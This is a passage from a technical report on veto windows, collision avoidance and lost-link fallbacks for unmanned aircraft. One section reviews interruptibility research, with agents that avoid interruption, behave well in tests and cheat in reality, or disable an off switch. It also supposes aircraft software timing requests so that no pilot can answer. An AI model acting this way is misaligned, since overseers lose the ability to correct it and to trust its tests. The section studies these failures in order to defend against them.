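But a working link doesn't show that the pilot was paying attention. In this example, the strike passes only if the chance that the pilot was attentive was at least 71% before the window opened. Even with an attentive pilot, the strike fails if the window is so short that only half of intended vetoes arrive in time, as with the 10-second window in the earlier timing example. Silence then raises the probability to only about 94%.

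A designer could add a "seen" button to confirm that somebody read the notice. But a pilot who has to press a button for every proposal loses much of the time that a veto window is meant to save, and may start pressing it by reflex. For an action as serious as the strike, the designer might as well require the pilot's approval.

### What this model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the pilot can catch the software's mistakes. Often both rely on the same camera image or outdated map, so whatever misleads the software is likely to mislead the pilot too. The strike passes only if the pilot vetoes at least 57% of wrong proposals. If the pilot vetoes wrong proposals no more often than right ones, silence is no evidence that a proposal is right.

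For the same reason, adding a second silent pilot helps less than it seems to. The probability would rise to 99.5% if the two pilots judged independently, each with the veto rates above, but the second may add almost nothing if both are looking at the same misleading picture.

The costs are also uncertain, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If missing the target costs 12 instead of 5, the strike's threshold falls to 89%, and the rule would let the aircraft attack even when no pilot can be reached. If missing it costs 2, the threshold rises to just over 98%, and the rule would forbid the strike even after an attentive pilot stayed silent. Nobody can measure the cost of a mistaken strike precisely enough to rule out errors of this size. For such actions, the formula is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a default than for making the decision.

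Having only two options is another simplification. Suppose the aircraft can hold instead, at a loss of 2, and that the pilot will then return and give the correct answer. After an attentive pilot's silence, striking has an expected loss of about 2.3 and cancelling the strike about 4.9. Holding is now the best choice, although the strike passed the original test. If the loss from waiting is low, acting on silence is therefore harder to justify, provided that somebody will answer.

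Finally, the model treats consent only as information, which implies that a sufficiently accurate machine would never need to ask for it. Many people think some decisions require a human's agreement however accurate the machine is. Whether silence can count as agreement is a moral question, and estimating probabilities cannot answer it.

### When silence gets a drone intercepted

The counter-drone protocol in *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* is a useful test of the rule because the consequences of silence are serious. If the operator of a suspicious drone does not answer, the default action is interdiction, which may mean jamming, catching or shooting down the drone.

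One of its procedures deals with a drone that is not broadcasting an identity. The counter-drone system searches a database for someone with permission to fly at that time and place. If it finds a name, the aviation authority asks that person to check the transmission. The authority permits immediate interdiction if the person replies "I am not flying" or doesn't reply at all.

This fails the rule badly, because the authority doesn't know whether its message arrived and is only guessing that the person in the database is flying the drone. Silence is also weak evidence about whether the guess is right. A listed operator at home can answer that the drone belongs to someone else, while one flying with a broken transmitter may be too busy with the fault to answer.

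The protocol is more lenient when a properly identified and authorised drone leaves its permitted area. As with a drone that overstays its permitted time, silence leads first to an order to stop, and to interdiction only after a further timeout. This leniency is reasonable because a drone with valid identification is less likely to be hostile. But the authority also knows much better whom to contact, so silence is stronger evidence here than in the case where it leads to immediate interdiction.

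A low threshold might justify acting anyway. If an unidentified drone is approaching a runway, leaving it alone could do far more harm than wrongly jamming it, so interdiction might be right even if the drone is probably harmless. In that case the location and the possible damage justify the action, and the operator's silence adds very little to the justification. The authority would need a risk assessment to establish this, but the protocol requires one when the operator replies that the transmission cannot be restored and not when the operator is silent. An operator with a dead phone therefore gets harsher treatment than one who admits being unable to comply. It would make more sense to assess the risk in both cases.

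The further timeout also looks short. The paper suggests that it should at least allow a safe landing, which takes about 25 seconds from 100 metres at 4 metres per second. If the operator takes 10 of those 25 seconds to read the order and react, the drone is still 40 metres up when the timeout ends. The paper's simulation would not have exposed this problem, because its figure of about 2.5 seconds for a single drone's exchange of messages leaves out the operator's response time.

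### Software that learns to prefer silence

The cases so far involve mistakes by the software, but a system that learns from rewards may also come to benefit from a pilot's silence. If it earns a reward whenever its proposals go ahead, then under management by exception it loses the reward when the pilot vetoes a request but still earns it when the pilot doesn't answer. It can therefore earn more by making requests that nobody will answer. Management by consent doesn't create this incentive, because an unanswered request earns no reward.

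*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the underlying problem with a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, only to keep it dry. These interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot learns to stay inside even though the reward for each task was right.

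Their aim was an agent (software that chooses actions) that learns as though nobody would interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, expresses the goal as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". Whether an agent meets it depends on a detail of how it learns. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as

reward now + γ × value of the next action

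where γ is a number below 1 that gives future rewards less weight. An algorithm called Q-learning fills in the best available next action. Another, Sarsa, fills in the action that really came next, even if a human imposed it. Sarsa therefore learns that situations in which humans intervene are worth less, and avoids them. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change fixes this, which is to fill in an action that the agent itself would have chosen.

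How an algorithm responds to interruptions depends on whether its objective takes account of the human's override. *AI Safety Gridworlds* instead attributes the difference between algorithms to whether they learn about the behaviour they are currently following ("on-policy") or about some other behaviour ("off-policy"). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is wrong, because the modified Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

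In another experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality. In both settings it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the real task was worth 2 points more than the simulated one. Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first tested its behaviour in simulation. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a 3-point penalty.

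| Learning method | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Choose reality, cheat openly and get caught |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Stay in simulation, where nobody intervenes, and cheat |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the highest total reward | Behave well in the test, then cheat in reality |

Each method produced the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that got caught are arguably the best of these, despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their cheating that the scoring is flawed.

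An agent that learns to ignore interventions can also fail to learn what impairs it. In another of their tests, an agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, while the rest avoided it but disabled the switch. An aircraft that learns to disregard vetoes might similarly fail to learn that a manoeuvre damages its controls. Designers can sometimes avoid this by having the algorithm treat damage as part of the environment and vetoes as external to it.

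These experiments concern interruptions in very simple worlds, so applying them to veto windows requires some extrapolation. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid interference. It can steer towards situations with less oversight, or change how its behaviour looks to the overseer. For an aircraft, the first might mean opening veto windows while the pilot is handling another request, and the second might mean proposing actions in a form that looks routine. The software could learn to do this without any concept of a pilot, given enough training in which badly timed requests led to higher rewards.

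Such a habit would also make silence weaker evidence. The pilot in the earlier example vetoes 80% of wrong proposals. If the software learned to send half of its wrong proposals when the pilot cannot respond, the pilot would stop only 40% of them. Silence would then raise the probability that a proposal is right to about 93%, and the strike would no longer pass.

In 2023, a US Air Force officer described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets and attacked its operator because the operator kept stopping it. The Air Force said it had never run such a simulation, and the officer later called it a thought experiment, so the story is not evidence of how any real system behaves. The story also depends on the default action, because removing the operator helps the drone only if it may fire without an answer. If it needed approval for each attack, it could not earn points without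 an operator.

The most direct protection is to keep the learning software from deciding when to ask the pilot. Separate, fixed software can open the veto windows, write the notices and, if the aircraft can safely wait, delay a request while the pilot is busy. The Department of Defense guide also recommends that newly learned behaviour not affect safety functions until somebody has validated it. For a veto window, that validation has to include busy and absent pilots, because tests with a pilot who watches every countdown can't show whether the software makes worse proposals when nobody is watching.

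## Automatic collision avoidance and the pilot's power to override it

Collision avoidance is the task in which civil aviation has gone furthest towards letting an unmanned aircraft act without waiting for its pilot to respond. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 150 knots each close the gap by about 150 metres every second, so if a pilot takes 20 seconds to respond, the aircraft will be about three kilometres closer together.

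Aviation rules rely on a pilot on board to look out of the window and keep away from other traffic. Unmanned aircraft instead need a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors to find nearby aircraft and works out how to avoid them. The American standards body RTCA publishes the two main standards. DO-365 covers such systems in general, and its third revision is RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022). DO-386 specifies one such system, ACAS Xu, which is meant for large unmanned aircraft. A March 2026 status list from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), included the third revision of DO-365, with a change dated March 2025, and the original DO-386 of December 2020. A later FAA list (2026) showed that the next revision, DO-365D, was still in preparation in June.

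### An encounter from detection to return

The alert times in DO-365 count down to the moment when an aircraft is no longer "well clear" of another. Under the first edition's criteria, this happens roughly when the two are within 450 feet vertically, are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and are about 35 seconds from their closest point. According to NASA's summary of that edition, the early alerts come 55 seconds before this moment and the warning 25 seconds before it, or roughly 90 and 60 seconds before the closest point.

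| Step | Time to closest point | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Depends on the sensor | Nobody needs to |
| Preventive alert | About 90 seconds | The pilot watches the other aircraft |
| Corrective alert | About 90 seconds | The pilot manoeuvres, normally after agreeing it with air traffic control |
| Warning | About 60 seconds | The pilot manoeuvres at once and tells the controller afterwards |
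| Resolution advisory | Depends on the calculated risk | The pilot or the autopilot carries it out, and the pilot may override the autopilot |
| Return to course | After the conflict | The pilot, with the controller's approval |

The preventive and corrective alerts have the same alert time. A preventive alert marks traffic that will pass fairly close on the present course but needs no manoeuvre, while a corrective alert means that the aircraft will no longer be well clear unless somebody acts.

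A resolution advisory is a specific instruction, such as "Climb" or "Turn left", given as a last resort to prevent a collision. According to EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), the European counterpart of DO-386, ACAS Xu merges the warning and the advisory into one alert. International rules give advisories priority over a controller's instructions.

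The controller therefore has less say as time runs out. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) describes the planned procedure. At a corrective alert, the pilot asks the controller for permission to manoeuvre, but may go ahead without it if the controller takes too long. Like an aircraft with a veto window, the pilot can act on a person's silence because there is little time to wait.

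### How ACAS Xu chooses a manoeuvre

The designers of ACAS Xu did most of the calculation before any flight. They described encounters as a set of possible situations, each with the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and assigned costs to the available actions and to outcomes such as a collision. A computer then worked out a value for each action in each situation:

Q(s, a) = −cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

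Here s is the present situation, a is an action such as climbing, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The last term is the value of the best action available in s′. The computer repeats the calculation until the values converge. In flight, the software looks up the values and compares the actions, allowing for uncertainty about the other aircraft's position.

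This resembles the calculation in Q-learning, but the aircraft doesn't learn from its encounters. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the values sit in fixed tables totalling 5 gigabytes. Vertical and horizontal manoeuvres have separate tables because solving both together would have been too difficult. ACAS Xu can therefore advise a climbing turn, but the climb and the turn are optimised separately.

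During the flight, the software also adds a penalty for changing its advice, blocks advice to descend at low altitude, and coordinates with equipped aircraft so that one climbs while the other descends. It usually first advises a climb or descent at 1,000 feet per minute, compared with 1,500 for airliners, because many unmanned aircraft cannot climb as fast.

The Navy put this software on board the Triton to avoid the delay of going through the pilot station. DO-365 allows up to 1 second for sending traffic data to the station, half a second for displaying it and 1 second for sending a command back. These limits add up to 2.5 seconds, not counting the pilot's own response time, and a pilot has only 2.5 seconds to respond to a follow-up advisory. Software on board can also keep working if the command link is lost.

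### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

ACAS Xu produces the advice, and an optional separate function can pass it to the autopilot. Scheff (2018), in *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)*, reviewed over a hundred documents for NASA to find out what such a function would have to do. His list included "Allow time for pilot intervention, if appropriate" and, from a draft by the RTCA committee, carrying out the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the advisory.

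If the link and the display use their full allowances, these two requirements leave the pilot a veto window of only 2.5 seconds to read the advice, judge it and object. If the design allows the pilot to intervene, Scheff's list also requires the warning time to include the pilot's response and the link delay in both directions. But an earlier warning would cause more false alarms, because the software would have to predict the other aircraft's path further ahead.

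NASA tested a design with no veto window (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019, *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results*). The simulated aircraft started the manoeuvre as soon as the advisory appeared, and the pilot could abort it once it had begun by disengaging the automatic function. This is level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts and then informs the human.

While the aircraft was following an advisory to climb, the pilot could still turn it but had to click "Disengage" before entering any other vertical command. The researchers required this to stop pilots from contradicting an advisory by accident. Four of the five pilots found the two-step process too cumbersome, and one complained of being "locked out".

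The Navy's Marcie Langelier described the same conflict at the National Academies workshop. She wanted an "intervene and cancel override" capability, but also an interface that might take some control away from the pilot during the event and even grey out information. Restricting the pilot in these ways can make sense, since a pilot in a hurry may do something worse than the software would, but a pilot with less information will also find it harder to recognise the rare case where the software is wrong.

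### How quickly remote pilots respond

The same NASA project measured how long pilots take to respond when they fly the manoeuvre themselves. In a first test, Rorie and colleagues gave scripted advisories to five pilots of crewed aircraft who had used collision-avoidance systems before. The pilots had no other tasks or traffic to deal with.

Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020), in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)*, then ran a more realistic simulation. Sixteen active-duty drone pilots flew a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, from a pilot station that the Air Force Research Laboratory had developed. Each flew four missions of about 45 minutes, with six planned conflicts per mission. They also talked to a controller, answered chat messages and dealt with system faults. Because the first group had been too slow, the station now filled in the advised heading or altitude automatically, so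 the pilot only had to click "Send".

| Alert and method | Average response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective alert | About 17 seconds | 55 seconds in the first DO-365 |
| First advisory, vertical, entered by hand | 4.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| First advisory, horizontal, entered by hand | 7.4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| First advisory, both at once, entered by hand | 9.1 seconds | 5 seconds |
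| First advisory, filled in automatically | 2.9 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Later advisory, filled in automatically | 2.7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

With the pre-filled commands, pilots responded to 97% of first advisories within the 5-second limit, while the earlier group's average response time for horizontal advisories had exceeded it. The two groups differed in other ways too, but clicking is clearly faster than typing a heading. A pilot can therefore approve an emergency manoeuvre in time if the pilot station has prepared it well.

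These results also help estimate the spread of response times, which the earlier timing example had to assume. For initial advisories, the average response time was 2.9 seconds, and 97% of responses came within 5 seconds. A lognormal curve with those values has a sigma of about 0.3, close to the figure for nuclear control rooms and half the 0.6 in the example. For later advisories, the average was 2.7 seconds, but only 70% of responses came within 2.5 seconds. The same calculation gives a sigma of about 1.2, which means a few responses were very slow. One curve doesn't fit both kinds of advisory, even for the same pilots at the same screen.

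Some of this slowness was deliberate. ACAS Xu changed its target heading four or five times in a typical horizontal advisory, and pilots complied with only 51% of the later headings, compared with 94% of vertical advisories. They were often turning the right way already and saw no point in another command.

For corrective alerts, the margin between 17 and 55 seconds wasn't always enough, because the alert depends on detecting the other aircraft early. The simulated drone could detect an aircraft 20 nautical miles away if that aircraft broadcast its position. Otherwise, the drone had to rely on radar with a range of 6.7 nautical miles. In the planned radar encounters, the two aircraft approached head-on at a combined speed of about 300 knots. That left at most 80 seconds between detection and meeting, less than the 90 seconds at which the corrective alert should start.

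The corrective alert in these radar encounters lasted only 16 seconds on average before an advisory replaced it. In 37 of 65 cases, the pilot had not manoeuvred when the advisory came. In another 16, the pilot manoeuvred but still got an advisory, and only 12 conflicts ended without one. The pilots' average response time was about 13 seconds, but this excludes the 37 cases in which the pilot ran out of time, so it is not evidence that pilots respond faster when they have less time.

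The task included talking to the controller, so the 17 seconds are not all thinking time. One of the nine losses of well-clear status against aircraft that broadcast their position followed a long wait on a busy frequency. A standard that gives the pilot 55 seconds still depends on sensor range and on the controller answering the radio.

### When the automatic manoeuvre doesn't start

Automatic collision avoidance removes the pilot's delay in responding to an advisory, but if it fails, the pilot needs time to notice and take over. Rorie and colleagues tested this with five active-duty drone pilots. Once in each trial, the pilot station showed that automatic avoidance had engaged, but the aircraft didn't manoeuvre and no alarm sounded. The pilot had to notice the failure, disengage the function and enter the manoeuvre by hand.

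When flying manually, these pilots made their first input about 2 seconds after the advisory and sent the manoeuvre after about 6 seconds. After an automation failure, they took nearly 9 seconds to make the first input and about 15 to send the manoeuvre. The researchers estimated that noticing the failure took 6.5 seconds. The remaining difference is probably due at least partly to the disengagement procedure.

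This delay would matter more in real operations. The pilots knew the experiment was about collision avoidance, and they saw a failure in every 45-minute trial. A pilot who has watched the function work for two years may take much longer to suspect a failure. An audible failure alarm, which the pilots asked for, would help with faults that the system can detect. The alarm should compare the aircraft's actual movement with the advisory, because in this test the pilot station showed "engaged" throughout.

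All five pilots nevertheless rated automatic avoidance as useful. The sixteen pilots from the main simulation were less keen. When Smith, Rorie and colleagues asked whether they wanted it (*UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, 2020), their answers averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most preferred to keep authority over avoidance manoeuvres in case the aircraft did something undesirable. Some would accept automatic execution if the pilot approved it first.

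The sixteen pilots had flown with pre-filled commands and no automatic manoeuvres, so they were judging something they had not tried in that study. The five had tried it, but five is too few to establish that experience changes pilots' minds. Collision avoidance standards widely allow automatic manoeuvres without the pilot's consent, but pilots are rather less accepting of them.

### MIDCAS and Auto GCAS

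The MIDCAS project tested a collision avoidance system that gave the remote pilot the first chance to act. Sweden, Germany, France, Italy and Spain ran the project through the European Defence Agency from 2009 to 2015. The system warned the pilot of a conflict and suggested ways to stay clear. If the pilot did not resolve the conflict, the aircraft was to make a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre by itself.

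The project flew the system on Sky-Y, an Italian unmanned demonstrator, in planned encounters with other aircraft. The flights showed that the equipment could combine data from several sensors to detect an approaching aircraft and steer away without a command. Such encounters cannot show how often a real pilot would miss the warning, or how often the system would manoeuvre unnecessarily over years of service. The simulator studies and long operational records are more useful for those questions.

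The best-known operational record comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its crewed F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When no margin remains between the path and the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

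The system's designers required it first to do no harm, then not to hinder the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order explains why it activates so late. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and an early recovery would interfere with their work. The system therefore waits until an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up already. The pilot can override the recovery.

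In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and his jet dived towards the ground. His instructor radioed him to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up as he was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Some of them might have recovered without it, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has very little chance of recovering.

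Late activation also changes what a pilot's silence means. Silence from an attentive pilot can suggest agreement, but in an F-16 heading for the ground it is evidence that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented, which makes the recovery more necessary. The system doesn't need to distinguish between the two conditions. A remote pilot's silence could also mean a broken link or a long conversation with a controller, so the approaching aircraft is the main justification for a late manoeuvre.

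### Why acting without consent is acceptable here, and where the reasons fail

Collision avoidance is a good candidate for automatic action because the deadline is short, the action is narrow, its effects are reversible and engineers have tested the logic extensively, although each of these reasons has exceptions.

The last of these is true of the software but less so of the whole system. DO-386 specifies the ACAS Xu algorithms in detail and includes tests for them, but it doesn't cover the pilot's display, which belongs to the ground station. Several of the problems in NASA's simulation arose in that display. Six of the nine losses of well-clear status mentioned above happened because the station had converted safe rates of climb into safe altitudes incorrectly, so pilots saw a climb or descent marked as safe when it wasn't. Manufacturers may also change some settings of ACAS Xu, and EUROCAE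 warns that its tests don't cover those changes.

Even the tested software cannot prevent every collision. One method researchers used to examine an earlier member of the ACAS X family, adaptive stress testing, uses machine learning to search for likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) attributes the remaining risk to sensor errors, slow pilots and the need to limit the number of alerts. Automatic execution helps only with slow pilots.

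ACAS Xu chooses from a narrow set of climbs, descents and turns, but a narrow set of actions can still have large consequences. *Learning-to-Fly* (2020), which proposes a different system for city drones, points out that ACAS Xu can steer away from another aircraft and close to a fixed obstacle. At high altitude, other aircraft are the only obstacles. ACAS Xu by default issues no advisories below 1,000 feet, and DO-365 doesn't apply to small drones below 400 feet. The case for automatic action therefore doesn't carry over to a delivery drone flying between buildings, where the software would also need to account for the buildings.

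Reversibility is the weakest of the four. An aircraft that climbs unnecessarily can usually descend again, but not if it collides with another aircraft during the climb. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that, according to FAA guidance, related systems on crewed aircraft can issue false advisories, including when an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat.

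Suppose an unmanned aircraft receives such an advisory and automatically climbs at 1,000 feet per minute while another aircraft is crossing 500 feet above. If the remote pilot needs 15 seconds to recognise the mistake and override it, the unmanned aircraft will have climbed 250 feet, half the gap. ACAS Xu should detect the second aircraft and change its advice. But if that aircraft doesn't broadcast its position and is approaching from behind, a radar like the one in NASA's simulation, which covered only a 110-degree arc, would miss it.

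An override would help here if the pilot knew about the second aircraft. In a real conflict, though, an override can cause the collision. In 2002, the collision-avoidance systems of two airliners approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew advised to climb followed a controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Coordinated advisories work only if neither aircraft does the opposite of what it is advised to do, so a pilot who overrides one also undermines the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

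The pilot must therefore be able to override automatic avoidance, but should need a better reason than general unease. As with the storm detour, even a very small chance of harm justifies acting, so the aircraft should follow many advisories that will turn out to be false. That argument weakens when the pilot can see that the manoeuvre leads towards other traffic. The pilot station should show the surrounding traffic during an automatic manoeuvre, because greying it out would remove the best grounds for an override.

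The survey reports that frequent false alarms have led crews to switch their systems to modes that give no advisories. This in effect vetoes every future manoeuvre, including the necessary ones. A designer who makes the system more sensitive to catch a few extra conflicts could therefore reduce protection, because more pilots will turn it off.

The short deadline is a stronger reason, but the NASA results support it mainly for follow-up advisories. With a prepared command and a working link, pilots nearly always approved the first advisory in time, so a designer could give them a 5-second veto window that also allowed early approval. If the pilot were absent, though, the aircraft would lose 5 seconds in every encounter. Pilots have only half as long to respond to follow-up advisories and missed that limit 30% of the time, so the aircraft should fly those without asking.

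Once the other aircraft has passed, the deadline no longer applies. In NASA's test, some versions of the system also turned the aircraft back to its course automatically, while the pilots took 4 to 8 seconds to notice that the conflict was over and call the controller. The aircraft could therefore start turning back before the controller had agreed. Rorie and colleagues suggest delaying the return until the pilot approves it. The aircraft loses little by flying on for another half a minute, and the controller may have put another aircraft on the old route in the meantime.

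## Losing the command link

After avoiding another aircraft, an unmanned aircraft can fly on while it waits for its pilot to approve the turn back to its route. If the command link fails, nobody can approve the turn, veto it or redirect the aircraft, so the aircraft follows its fallback. Its operators have to decide beforehand what the fallback should be and how long the aircraft should wait before starting it.

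### When an interruption becomes a lost link

Radio links often drop out for a few seconds and recover by themselves, so the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, distinguishes a short gap from a lost link. Its definitions are in *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Telecommunications, Volume VI* (2021), and the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) adopts them directly as national standards.

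| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal link state | The link is good enough for the pilot to manage the flight safely and in time |
| Link interruption | The link is temporarily missing, patchy, too slow or unreliable, but the decision time has not run out |
| Lost-link decision time | The longest that the link may stay inadequate before the system counts it as lost |
| Lost-link state | The interruption has outlasted the decision time, and the pilot cannot manage the flight safely |

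These definitions depend on whether the pilot can manage the flight, so a link can count as interrupted while a signal is still getting through. If position reports arrive ten seconds late, for example, the pilot may be unable to steer around traffic.

The two directions of the link can also fail separately. If only the signal from the aircraft fails, the pilot's screen freezes while the aircraft still receives commands. ICAO's volume therefore requires automatic monitoring of transmission and reception at both ends. It also lets either the system or the pilot start the lost-link state once the decision time has passed.

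*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by NASA researchers Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, reproduces a timeline that the firm Cavan Solutions developed for the FAA, showing what happens after an unmanned aircraft loses its command link.

| Point | What happens | Who directs the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The link becomes inadequate and the decision time starts | The pilot may try, but commands may not arrive |
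| T0 | The decision time runs out and the aircraft changes its transponder code | The fallback |
| T0 to T1 | The aircraft usually continues on its route for a set period | The fallback |
| T1 | The next part of the fallback starts, such as a hold or a diversion | The fallback |
| T2 | The link works again | The fallback, until the pilot acts |
| T3 | The pilot and the controller have restored normal flight | The pilot |

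If the link recovers before T0, the system returns to the nominal state and no fallback starts. The period between T0 and T1 gives air traffic controllers time to notice the problem and move other aircraft out of the way.

### What applies from 26 November 2026

ICAO's council adopted Volume VI in March 2021, and it is due to become applicable on 26 November 2026. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) comes into force on the same day.

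ICAO originally set the same date for its standards for operators, Part IV of Annex 6. In *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, written for the international federation of air traffic controllers, Diotalevi (2026) says that ICAO's technical commission has recommended a delay until November 2030. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) proposed supporting a postponement but listed no change to Volume VI. By May, Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) included a first amendment to Part IV, which suggests that ICAO has adopted the delay.

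The link standards will therefore probably apply four years before the operator standards they rely on. Volume VI refers to Annex 6 for the operations manual and for the oversight of companies that provide links. Its chapters on particular satellite and ground systems are still empty.

The volume also does not give a decision time in seconds. It requires only that the time suit the airspace. Diotalevi reports that ICAO has agreed to publish initial values for link performance in specific scenarios, especially over the high seas. The panel is also checking whether the delay in the link will require more space between aircraft. He thinks wider spacing is a real possibility near airports and would be a "major defeat" for the panel, which had assumed controllers would notice no difference.

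### How long the aircraft should wait

A 2020 paper for an ICAO panel proposed a decision time of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and 240 seconds elsewhere. An aircraft cruising at 160 knots travels about 20 kilometres in 240 seconds.

A short decision time causes needless fallbacks, while a long one leaves the aircraft without a pilot for longer after a real failure. Suppose the lengths of gaps that end by themselves follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds. The share of these gaps that outlast a decision time of T seconds is then e^(−T/10).

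| Decision time | Needless fallbacks per 1,000 short gaps | Distance flown before the fallback starts, at 100 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 607 | 0.3 km |
| 10 seconds | 368 | 0.5 km |
| 30 seconds | 50 | 1.5 km |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 3.1 km |
| 240 seconds | Practically none | 12 km |

Increasing the wait from 5 to 30 seconds prevents more than 550 needless fallbacks, and the aircraft flies little more than a kilometre farther before the fallback begins. Increasing it from 60 to 240 seconds prevents only two more fallbacks and adds about 9 kilometres to that distance.

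A designer can put both harms into one formula. Let τ be the average length of a short gap, n the number of short gaps for every real loss, F the harm from a needless fallback, and u the harm from each second without a pilot after a real loss. The expected harm for each real loss is roughly

n × F × e^(−T/τ) + u × T

which is lowest when

T = τ × ln(nF / uτ)

If there are 100 short gaps for every real loss and a needless fallback does as much harm as 20 seconds without a pilot, the best decision time is about 53 seconds. If each second without a pilot becomes ten times as harmful, as it might near an airport, the best time falls to 30 seconds. But if needless fallbacks also become ten times as harmful, the best time returns to 53 seconds. A shorter timer near airports therefore makes sense only if the fallback causes little disruption, for example because the aircraft starts by continuing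 on its route.

The lengths of real signal gaps don't follow a single distribution, because gaps have different causes. A banking aircraft may block its own antenna for seconds, while a hill may block the signal for minutes. If one gap in ten comes from a hill and lasts three minutes, a 60-second timer will cause about 100 needless fallbacks per 1,000 gaps. The operator can avoid many of these by changing the route or by marking in advance where the aircraft is likely to lose the signal.

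### What each fallback needs

A fallback usually combines several actions. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a notice for controllers, recommends that every lost-link procedure include at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and places to end the flight if recovery isn't feasible.

Continuing the route surprises controllers least. It is safe if the route ends in a landing, the aircraft has enough fuel and the weather en route is still acceptable. It works badly if the pilot was following a controller's temporary heading when the link failed. Controllers near busy airports often give such headings to guide aircraft between published routes, and an aircraft that keeps flying one may head away from its destination.

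If the link is likely to recover soon, the aircraft can hold instead, provided it has fuel or charge to spare and the airspace is clear. It should hold where reception is good. A drone that loses its signal behind a hill and hovers there may stay out of contact until its battery runs low, so it would do better to climb or return to where the link last worked.

Returning suits short flights, because the signal usually improves as the aircraft gets closer and the operator knows the landing place. Ljungren and McLaughlin (2024), in *Automation Enabling Multiple UAS at the Same Time (Safely and Legally)*, describe a system for supervising several small drones in which a link problem triggers a return to a safe landing zone. The drones store the boundaries of their operating area and the no-fly zones on board, so they can stay within these limits without the link. A return can still fail because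 of a headwind, a new obstacle or a launch boat that has moved. The failure of a shared transmitter may also send every drone back to the same place at once, so the drones need separate altitudes or landing places.

When home is too far away, the aircraft can land at a site the operator chose beforehand. The operator has to know that the site will be empty, which is easier for a fenced yard than for a sports field. Ljungren and McLaughlin's drones slow down before an emergency landing in case somebody is underneath. By 10 feet above the ground, the drone's energy has to be below their threshold for serious injury.

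Ending the flight means forcing the aircraft down, for example by stopping its engine or opening a parachute. This can be the right choice if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area and the ground below is empty. It is irreversible, so triggering it by mistake can destroy a healthy aircraft. In March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft, crashed in California after receiving a termination signal from another test range. Staff there were testing their equipment and did not know that the aircraft was flying.

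### DO-400 and the route over Dallas

Unmanned aircraft that share airspace with airliners need a fallback that controllers can predict. RTCA's *Guidance Material* (2023), or DO-400, proposes standard lost-link procedures for unmanned aircraft on instrument flight plans, which controllers help keep apart from other traffic. It doesn't cover small drones under the FAA's Part 107 rules, rotorcraft or emergencies.

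According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*, DO-400's developers wanted other pilots and controllers to be able to predict what an aircraft would do after losing its link, without knowing its type or operator. Until then, the FAA had written procedures for individual aircraft into lengthy waivers. DO-400 becomes official American guidance only if the FAA formally adopts it.

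Sakakeeny and colleagues summarise its procedure for an aircraft approaching its destination:

1. Continue to the end of the last clearance from air traffic control.
2. If already on a published arrival route, complete that route.
3. Go to the starting point of the published approach named in the flight plan.
4. Fly the approach and land.

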